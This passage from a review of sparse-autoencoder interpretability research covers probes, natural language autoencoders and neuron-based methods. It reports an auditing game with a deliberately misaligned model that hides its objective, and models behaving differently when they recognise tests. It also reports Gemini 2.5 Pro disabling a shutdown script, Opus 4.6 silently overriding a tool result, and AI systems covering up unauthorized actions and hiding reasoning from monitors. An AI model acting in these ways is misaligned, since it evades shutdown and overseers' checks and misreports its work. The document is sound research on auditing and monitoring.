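Unlike most discovery cases, this one included a comparison with a search that didn't use an SAE. Peng and colleagues report that the full method did better than a version that selected individual numbers directly from the embeddings. It also did better than topic models, word-sequence counts and prompting a language model for hypotheses.

A year later, Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, generated hypotheses with two language-model agents and no SAE. One agent proposes a hypothesis, and the other writes and runs code to test it, controlling for other possible causes. The first agent then revises the hypothesis based on the results. The researchers compared methods by how accurately each one's hypotheses predicted outcomes on ten tasks. With GPT-4o making the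 predictions, the agents' hypotheses beat those from HypotheSAEs on all ten, by about 4 to 18 percentage points on ordinary test data. GPT-4o also beat HypotheSAEs on eight of the ten when asked to reason its way to an answer without any hypotheses.

Five of the tasks had fewer than 1,000 examples, which is very little for training an SAE. On the largest, which had 40,000 congressional speeches for training, HypotheSAEs scored 73.9 percent, the agents 79.4 percent, and GPT-4o without hypotheses 73.7 percent. Besides helping with prediction, hypotheses can show a political scientist what distinguishes the parties, which GPT-4o's unaided answers don't.

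The speeches also show how a search can go wrong. HypotheSAEs found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" strongly predicted a Republican speaker. But members of the majority party use this phrase most, and 95 percent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the phrase predicted a Democratic speaker. The agents found the same correlation and rejected it after controlling for the session. When data scientists reviewed the accepted hypotheses, they rejected fewer than 5 percent of the agents' and 20 to 25 percent of those from earlier methods. Peng and colleagues are right that a researcher can check a hypothesis without the latent, but the researcher has to consider other explanations for the correlation as well as whether it holds.

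Researchers have continued to use SAEs in this way. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method for finding how two collections of documents differ. For each latent, the method compares the share of documents that activate it in the two collections. Among latents whose shares differ by more than 3 percentage points, it keeps up to 200 with the largest differences, and a language model turns these into hypotheses. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses hypothesis generation to study which features of a text indicate that an AI wrote it.

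### Faults in datasets

The teams that reported the main negative results on probing also found latents useful for checking their own data. When Smith and colleagues looked for latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best seemed to fire on question marks. They checked and found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They removed this and other formatting clues, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before training their probes.

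The researchers were not sure they would have noticed the question marks if they had used only linear probes and not read through the data. An SAE from a different model might also have worked, since the fault was in the dataset. A team could therefore check its data with a small public model's SAEs before training anything on a larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A classifier that uses only the last token could therefore do well without learning anything about how AI writes.

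Another of their datasets, CoLA, is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences it fired on despite a "grammatical" label looked ungrammatical to the researchers too. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25 percent of them. In a check by CoLA's creators, native speakers disagreed with only 13 percent of the labels, so some of the 25 percent may be model errors or matters of taste.

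Simpler methods found both faults. The predictions of an ordinary linear probe trained on CoLA differed from the labels on many of the same kinds of sentences. For the AI texts, the researchers ran a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that its scores were highest on punctuation. This would be a good reason to check how the texts ended.

On the CoLA sentences that the panel considered mislabelled, the latent agreed with the panel much more often than the ordinary probe did. The probe had been trained on the faulty labels, and the SAE had not. But the two were about equally accurate on the panel's labels overall, so the latent must have done worse than the probe on the correctly labelled sentences. It would be more useful for finding labelling mistakes than for building a better grammar checker.

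Kantamneni and colleagues see other possible advantages in SAEs. A linear probe gives one direction, which may mix several clues, while an SAE can list them separately. Neuronpedia also provides ready-made descriptions, so the search takes little work. But automated descriptions can mislead. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching by description would have missed it.

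### What a successful search shows

In these dataset checks, the researchers ran the simpler method after they had learned from the SAE what to look for. That probably makes the simpler method look better than it is, because a list of high-scoring punctuation marks is easier to interpret for someone who already suspects punctuation. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found their clues without SAEs given more time, but they can't repeat the search now that they know the answer.

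The same difficulty affects a striking discovery made with an SAE. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identifies the latent that steered the original model most strongly towards misalignment. In the training documents, this latent fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and among jailbreak prompts, on those that ask the model to take on a different character.

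OpenAI researchers called one latent the "toxic persona" latent. They think it represents a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. This could explain emergent misalignment. Training on bad code may make the model act more like a character who would also give bad advice about money or health.

The evidence for this label is good because it covers both what activates the latent and what the latent does to the output. But the discovery may not have needed an SAE. A researcher could subtract the model's average activation before the harmful training from its average afterwards, and steer with the difference. They could then run that direction over ordinary text, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their probe, and read the passages that scored highest. Without making that comparison, we can't know whether those passages would be the same villains' lines or a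 confusing mixture.

A case study of this kind can show that an SAE is enough to find something and, if other evidence confirms it, that the finding is true, but not that the SAE was necessary or even the quickest method. Readers also can't tell how many searches found nothing, since people rarely write those up. A fair test would give investigators with and without an SAE the same model and the same amount of time, without telling any of them the answer, and would count failures as well as successes.

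### The hidden-objective game

Anthropic has run similar tests. In 2025, teams of researchers played an auditing game in which they had to discover the hidden objective of a model that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. In later versions, AI agents did the auditing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup most fully.

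The model is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data included documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The paper supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to recommending doctors. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is knowingly exploiting the errors of reward models, rather than just list its odd habits.

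Earlier agents could win with the help of an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented paper, but they failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the SAE had worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. A company auditing its own model could search that data directly. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that such data may be very rare in practice, or that a model's misalignment may not come from any particular documents.

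### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced an alternative to SAEs in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of active latents. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One generates an explanation of an activation, and the other produces an approximate reconstruction of the activation from that explanation alone. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, as in an SAE.

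The first copy has never received an activation as input, so it writes nonsense without preliminary training. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that lead to better reconstructions, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The training doesn't directly reward explanations for being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

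The explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one explanation named a historical source that wasn't in the text. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. The researchers could check claims about the text, but not claims about what the model was thinking.

Researchers tested NLAs on the hidden-objective game and compared them with other tools, including SAEs. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the misaligned model with different combinations of conversation, training-data search, an SAE and an NLA. They trained the SAE and the NLA on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents.

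Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12 and 15 percent of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3 percent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably improve the win rate in any combination. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but the agents found no latent for the idea that connected those habits.

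This tests the discovery defence directly, because the agents didn't know the answer and ran the same search with and without an SAE. But it is only one game, and some conditions favoured the NLA. The NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford paper, while the SAE had to learn everything from general text. An auditor with access to the weights could use this advantage in a real investigation too.

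The choice of layer is a more serious problem. The researchers trained both tools on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the NLA's explanations mentioned specific habits but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use. The SAE used the same layer and still didn't help, so the choice of layer casts more doubt on how well the NLA would do elsewhere than on the comparison between the two.

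The NLA's success was also limited. Even the best agents without training data failed at least 85 percent of the time, and NLAs did not help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. The NLA also brought no benefit when agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the Oxford documents. Many agents found those documents almost immediately by searching for terms such as "reward model".

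### Suspicions that a model doesn't voice

Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. Models sometimes mention this suspicion in their written reasoning, but they could also have it without writing it down.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA explanations at 50 random tokens in each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the response as showing awareness if any explanation described the situation as a test. They found signs of awareness on 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations with Claude. On 7 of 16 evaluations, explanations suggested awareness in more than 5 percent of responses, although the model never mentioned it.

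Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspected a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. They found the steering directions by comparing activations on two prompts, one of which told the model it was being tested, rather than by using SAE latents. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also detect the suspicion. They prefer NLAs to asking because a model might answer dishonestly, or might realise it had been in a test only when asked.

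NLAs have also led to at least one discovery that researchers later confirmed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. They searched for such examples and found them.

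SAEs still have practical advantages over NLAs. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long conversation or to monitor a model throughout training. The reinforcement learning alone for Gemma 3 27B's NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. An SAE needs only a few simple calculations per activation, and its output leaves much less room for fabrication.

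In one case, Anthropic used both NLAs and SAEs. The researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and Opus 4.6 had to report the result. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The researchers then traced the computation through SAE latents and found that some latents for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the question. These influenced the final answer more than a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output.

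## What research groups did next

By early 2025, teams that had spent a year or more on SAEs had to decide whether to continue. Their decisions show how informed researchers interpreted the evidence, but don't measure how well SAEs work. A team may drop a useful method because it has found a better project, or keep a weak method because it has already built the tools. The reasons a team gives are therefore more informative than its decision.

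### DeepMind's decision in March 2025

Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on studying and improving SAEs rather than using them. The team would keep SAEs as one of its tools, and the researchers said they did not consider SAEs useless or want everyone to stop working on them. But they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. Some of them, including Lieberum and Rajamanoharan, had released Gemma Scope only seven months earlier, so they had little to gain from this conclusion.

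Smith and colleagues found the results of their own experiment on harmful intent disheartening, but not enough to justify a change of direction. They also considered the results of Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues on steering. They did not treat any one of these failures as strong evidence, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs best. The shortage of clear successes concerned them more. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where SAEs beat the baselines.

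Weak pieces of evidence can add up, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a transformative SAE would beat the baseline on half of well-chosen tasks, and a mediocre one on a tenth of them. One loss would then cut the odds that SAEs are transformative to 56 percent of their starting value, and four independent losses would cut them to about 10 percent of it. But the four actual sets of tests were not independent, because three relied mainly on Gemma Scope, and a fault in those SAEs could have lowered the scores in all three. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the SAEs of 2025 than against all possible SAEs.

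Smith and colleagues were also cautious about the future of SAEs, because they found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They were more confident that current SAEs were far from meeting the most ambitious hope, that latents would match a single true set of concepts inside the model, and they doubted that such a set exists. A less accurate tool could still help with problems such as working out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. But if SAEs were eventually going to help with such problems, the team expected that they would already have made something new possible.

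The team advised other SAE researchers to spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and instead to pick a known flaw, work out its cause and check that a change reduces it. Matryoshka SAEs were an encouraging example, because a fairly small change to the loss had substantially reduced absorption. The team also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute. Researchers who no longer expect to find the model's true concepts might accept slightly worse latents in exchange.

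The DeepMind researchers said they might return to SAEs if they saw a particularly important and tractable project, or if others made progress on the core problems. In the meantime, they planned to study how training changes models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a wider change in the team's work. The team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and now chose problems by how much a solution would help make artificial general intelligence safe. It measured its progress with "proxy tasks", which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones, such as getting a model to stop behaving differently when it notices it is being tested. These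 differ from proxy metrics such as explained variance, which the team blamed for much of its slow progress on SAEs.

Nanda and colleagues used SAEs as their main case study. They called SAEs a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things inside a model, such as the latents that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. For researchers who already have a clear concept to study, they recommended building a dataset for it instead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda said more bluntly that SAEs were "actually pretty great" at suggesting hypotheses that nobody expected, but did worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when the concept was known. Peng and colleagues had proposed almost the same distinction.

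The team's favourite example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector from just two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they steered the model away from the idea of being tested with this vector, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

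Nanda and colleagues point out that SAEs did not beat this simple vector, although one hope for SAEs had been that they would find better and cleaner directions. The case is more realistic than AxBench because Anthropic needed the answer before it released a model. But it still involved steering with a concept that researchers had chosen in advance, a task on which SAE latents had already performed worse than difference-in-means directions.

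In another investigation, the DeepMind team used no tools for examining the model's internals. Its researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they investigated no further. The team didn't try an SAE on this problem, so the case doesn't compare SAEs with simpler methods, but it illustrates the team's new rule of trying the simplest methods first and moving to complicated ones only when those fail.

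The rule still allowed some SAE research. Nanda and colleagues remained enthusiastic about using SAEs to find evidence that a model is scheming, and they suggested the hidden-objective game as a good test, though they warned that many people were already working on it. They no longer considered lower reconstruction error a worthwhile goal in itself, because they could not say what a given error implied about what an SAE could do. In the same month, despite the team's change of priorities, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models.

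Some researchers rejected the wider argument. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. The essay cites progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a particular computation. Someone could accept this goal, which SAEs were meant to serve, and still prefer another method. Nanda and colleagues did not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed, but they called it one bet among several and wanted researchers to judge it by its results on tasks, as they would any other approach.

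### Anthropic in 2026

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, takes a looser approach. According to Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind, the team starts from an odd behaviour or an interesting question and explores it with latents, probes and steering until it finds an explanation. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking the explanation at the end, but not particularly helpful before then. Nanda and colleagues thought this approach worked unusually well for Lindsey's team, partly because the team is among the first to study each new Claude model and so has plenty of behaviour left to discover.

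SAEs were still part of this work in mid-2026. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, called them "a valuable tool" for describing behaviour that matters for safety. Anthropic's researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model does something concerning, then look for important latents that were active in it. These latents may represent something more general, such as distress or awareness of being tested. Researchers can then use them to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour arose.

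Der and colleagues also described two practical problems. An SAE analyses one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations to read. Many of those latents are "boring" because they respond to syntax or to the exact words the model used.

They tried to solve both problems by averaging the activations over each conversational turn (one user message or one model reply) and training an SAE on the averages. For a 1,000-token reply and an L0 of 50, an ordinary SAE produces 50,000 latent activations to read, while the turn-averaged one produces 50. Averaging should also weaken what is specific to single words and preserve what stays constant across the reply.

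In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The strongest latents in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest latent in the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an investigator wants to know.

To compare the two SAEs more systematically, Der and colleagues trained both on the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge their latents. Claude preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But when it had to use the latents to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95 percent with ordinary ones, which often capture specific phrases. Der and colleagues presented these results as preliminary. They compared the SAEs only with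 each other, so the figures don't show whether either would give an investigator more information than a language model could by reading the transcript.

Anthropic was developing other ways to read activations at the same time, including Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders. In the October edition of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each input of a calculation changes each output. The original lens averages Jacobians over many tokens to find which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses.

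In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced a change at Anthropic similar to DeepMind's. The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, its priorities had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

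Much of Lindsey's explanation concerns what safety work now requires. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, so investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic had also become more worried that reading a model's written reasoning would stop being enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

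This complicates DeepMind's lesson from the shutdown case, where reading the reasoning was enough because the model had written down its confusion. If models write down less of what influences them, researchers will depend more on tools that read activations, which include SAEs but also linear probes and natural language autoencoders.

Lindsey also acknowledged that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text were making better progress, and Anthropic was building monitors on them for models in production, although they were not yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard. Since SAEs were Anthropic's best-known attempt at decomposition, the shift makes one of their original purposes less important to the company. It is not a judgment on SAEs, though, because in June, when the shift was already under way, Anthropic's researchers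 were still using them to investigate transcripts and calling them valuable.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

Goodfire questioned whether models need to be decomposed, while DeepMind and Anthropic were reconsidering how much effort to spend on decomposing them. Researchers had turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed.

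They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only some of its neurons on each token. In models of this type, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. On each pass through the model, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero, and prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This matters because weak activations are often the hardest to explain, and the model can predict nearly as well without most of them.

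Earlier researchers mostly checked whether the texts that activate a neuron have something in common. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire also traced which earlier neurons cause it to fire and which later ones use its output, then grouped its firings into "modes" by function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that these had only a few modes.

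AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

In a stricter test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that replacing those activations could have undone. A description that merely sounded right would fail, because restoring the predictions requires roughly the right activation strength on each token.

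An earlier companion essay, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes the broader claim that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that an image-recognition network seemed to store a car feature across several neurons for dogs, and this became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, and that the network was therefore not storing a car feature there.

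The essay also describes a test of the superposition hypothesis. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they have too few neurons, smaller networks should have more neurons that mix concepts. Cammarata trained versions of an improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had a neuron for each kind. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original design were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in a version with newer architectural features and the same size and training data.

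For language models, the evidence in the essay is less complete. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Bricken and colleagues had found neurons much harder to interpret, but they studied a tiny one-layer model with simpler tools.

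The estimate depends on what counts as a single concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one concept that grew by understandable steps, but a rater who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages change with the thresholds used.

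The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

### Objections to the neuron results

Four days after Goodfire published its study, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) replied with *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The writer praised the work but questioned how far the results would extend, arguing that they depend entirely on which texts the researchers used. People want interpretability largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may fail.

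In the reply, testingthewaters proposes testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests a simple baseline test of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The reply contains no evidence that Goodfire's descriptions fail on such inputs. But SAE probes did well on familiar data and worse on new kinds, so it would be unwise to assume neurons will do better.

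The 95 percent figure is also easier to reach than it sounds. Few random passages mention Colorado, so they are easy to distinguish from passages that activate the Colorado neuron. An overbroad description such as "places in the western United States" would probably score nearly as well. Gao and colleagues had found the same weakness in automated interpretation of latents. The test that repaired the model's predictions is better evidence, though it covers only strong activations.

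Superposition could still occur even if every neuron had one clear job, because some concepts might exist only as combinations of neurons that each have a different main job. Goodfire's figures don't rule this out, since they give the share of neurons that people can describe, not the share of the model's concepts that have a neuron. Cammarata's experiments with smaller networks are evidence against such concepts, but they used image models, and a language model has far more to represent.

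Neurons also cannot directly replace many existing SAEs. Most of the probing and steering experiments used the activation that passes between layers, whose individual values are not the outputs of single neurons. Interpreting that activation through neurons requires tracing which neurons write to it and which read from it.

Researchers would still have to show that readable neurons are useful for practical tasks, as they had to for readable latents. Tigges and colleagues' main tests measure how well a description predicts a neuron's activity and how much the model relies on the neuron's strongest activations. A practical task such as detecting harmful requests may still take a combination of many neurons, and the neurons would have to do better than a linear probe.

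## How long the practical tests took, and why

The first large comparison between SAEs and linear probes came in February 2025. Whether that was late depends on the chosen starting date and on which earlier tests count.

### The dates

Sparse autoencoders existed long before they became popular. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create AxBench, traces their history in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), the notes to his comic song about interpretability. The basic design appears in course notes from 2011, and a method called SPINE applied it to word vectors in 2017. Conjecture tried it on a small language model in December 2022.

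The fairest starting date is 4 October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published their results, because most researchers took up SAEs after that. Cunningham and colleagues had published theirs a few weeks earlier, but starting from their paper gives almost the same intervals.

The earliest unfavourable comparison seems to be in *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, February 2024), a test of editing facts. The table lists it with the main unfavourable results that followed. The last three columns count calendar months from Conjecture's report, Bricken and colleagues' paper, and the release of Gemma Scope in August 2024.

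| Study | Date | From Conjecture | From Bricken and colleagues | From Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (editing facts) | February 2024 | 14 | 4 | before release |
| Chaudhary and Geiger (editing facts) | September 2024 | 21 | 11 | 1 |
| Farrell and colleagues (unlearning) | October 2024 | 22 | 12 | 2 |
| Wu and colleagues (steering) | January 2025 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues (classification) | February 2025 | 26 | 16 | 6 |
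| Smith and colleagues (harmful intent) | March 2025 | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Counting by calendar month slightly understates some intervals. DeepMind's post, for example, appeared on 26 March 2025, nearly 18 months after Bricken and colleagues' paper. The delay was two years or more only for the last three studies, and only if the count starts with Conjecture.

The table leaves out favourable results, some of which came early. Marks and colleagues had published their professor-and-nurse classifier by the start of May 2024. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from early 2024, describes a small steering test on GPT-2 XL, an older open model. Steering with a single anger latent gave a better trade-off than using an existing anger steering vector, but the results for weddings were mixed.

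Researchers were trying SAEs on practical tasks within about seven months, but it took more than twice as long for anyone to publish a test that covered hundreds of concepts or datasets and used strong baselines.

### An early result that few people counted

Huang and colleagues compared seven methods of editing Llama 2 7B to change one fact about a subject while leaving other facts alone. The test covered cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. As in similar tests, the score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 50 percent.

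The SAE scored 48.6 percent on cities, people and other items held back from training, compared with 39.5 for principal component analysis, 52.2 for a method that selects individual neurons, and 60.1 for the researchers' new method. When the researchers held back wordings instead of items, the SAE scored 46.8 and their method scored 65.6. By this measure, editing with the SAE was slightly worse than leaving the model alone.

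This result calls for caution. The researchers had trained the SAE themselves, and they warned that SAE edits become less faithful to the model as reconstruction error grows. The best-performing methods had learned from examples of the desired edits, which SAEs don't use in training. The researchers attributed the SAE's low score to this lack of supervision, but their abstract doesn't mention this explanation.

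A year later, Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they knew of only two negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks, those of Chaudhary and Geiger and of Farrell and colleagues. They cited RAVEL, but only in a list of new benchmarks. Chaudhary and Geiger's test was much like RAVEL's, so it is hard to see why only theirs counted as a negative result. Part of the apparent delay therefore came from slowness to recognize a negative result that had already been published.

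The early critics were also a small group. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both fact-editing studies, and Potts and Zhengxuan Wu worked on both RAVEL and AxBench. The rival methods they had developed, some of which did well in these tests, gave them a reason to test SAEs while many SAE researchers were still working out how to train them.

### Warnings in advance

On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which turned out to be the one on Claude 3 Sonnet. A market on the prediction site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, lists them with his probabilities.

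He was almost certain that people would inspect the latents (99 percent) and that the researchers would steer with a few hand-picked ones (95 percent). He also expected a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task (80 percent). He gave no more than 25 percent to any result that would show SAEs competing with other methods. He gave 20 percent to fine-tuning through an SAE beating LoRA, and 5 percent to arbitrary edits that the researchers had not chosen by looking at the latents.

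In *EIS XIII* (2024), written the day Anthropic's paper came out, Casper judged that it had done the three things he thought likely and none of the other seven. He scored it at −0.74, the difference between those three successes and the 3.74 expected from his ten probabilities. The shortfall is small, but his main complaint was that Anthropic had shown "streetlight demos" and hand-picked examples without showing that SAEs could compete with existing methods on practical tasks.

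Casper didn't think SAE research was misguided, and he praised Marks and colleagues' classifier. He also conceded that fair comparisons would be difficult because SAEs, unlike most rival methods, need a lot of compute before anyone can use them. One reader commented on his post that finding out whether SAEs worked on large models was important in itself, and that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but not the large-scale experiment.

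Potts gave a similar warning on 5 August 2024, when he posted that "the rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature to me". He said there was no record of empirical successes that justified neglecting other methods. His group had already published RAVEL, so he was not neutral, but his description of the evidence was largely fair.

Both men warned that the evidence was missing, but they did not predict that SAEs would fail. Casper was quite optimistic in October 2024. Nanda had set up a forecasting question on whether SAEs or a similar method would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year, and Casper thought the forecast of 63 percent was too low.

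The Manifold market had a much higher bar. It would resolve to "yes" only if researchers achieved at least eight of Casper's ten items by late May 2025 on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" after its creator presumed that this had not happened and invited anyone who disagreed to make their case. The result is weak evidence about whether SAEs had become useful for one or two of the items.

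### No known answers

Researchers often say that SAEs were tested slowly because there was no list of true features to check them against. The lack of such a list did shape the early work. In its first progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team found language models slow to experiment on and had no ground truth for them, so it looked for simpler models whose workings it already knew.

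The team tried models built to carry out a known program, but these had to be compressed before they were suitable, and the team came to think this might be very hard to do without changing the program. It also tried one of the tiny networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*, but the network was too simple for the team to learn much about language models from it. Makelov and colleagues found a better workaround in 2024 by using labelled sentences to build their own list of directions for one narrow task.

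Researchers still had no list of a model's true features when they ran the large practical tests, so the lack of one can't explain the tests' timing. If anything, it was a reason to run them sooner, since Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both cited it when explaining why they turned to practical tasks.

### Easier things to improve

Researchers could instead work on proxy metrics, and show within a short time that a new design reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues list the publication dates of eight SAE designs. The original came out in October 2023, and six more followed between 26 April and 31 July 2024. Of the studies in the table, only RAVEL had appeared by then.

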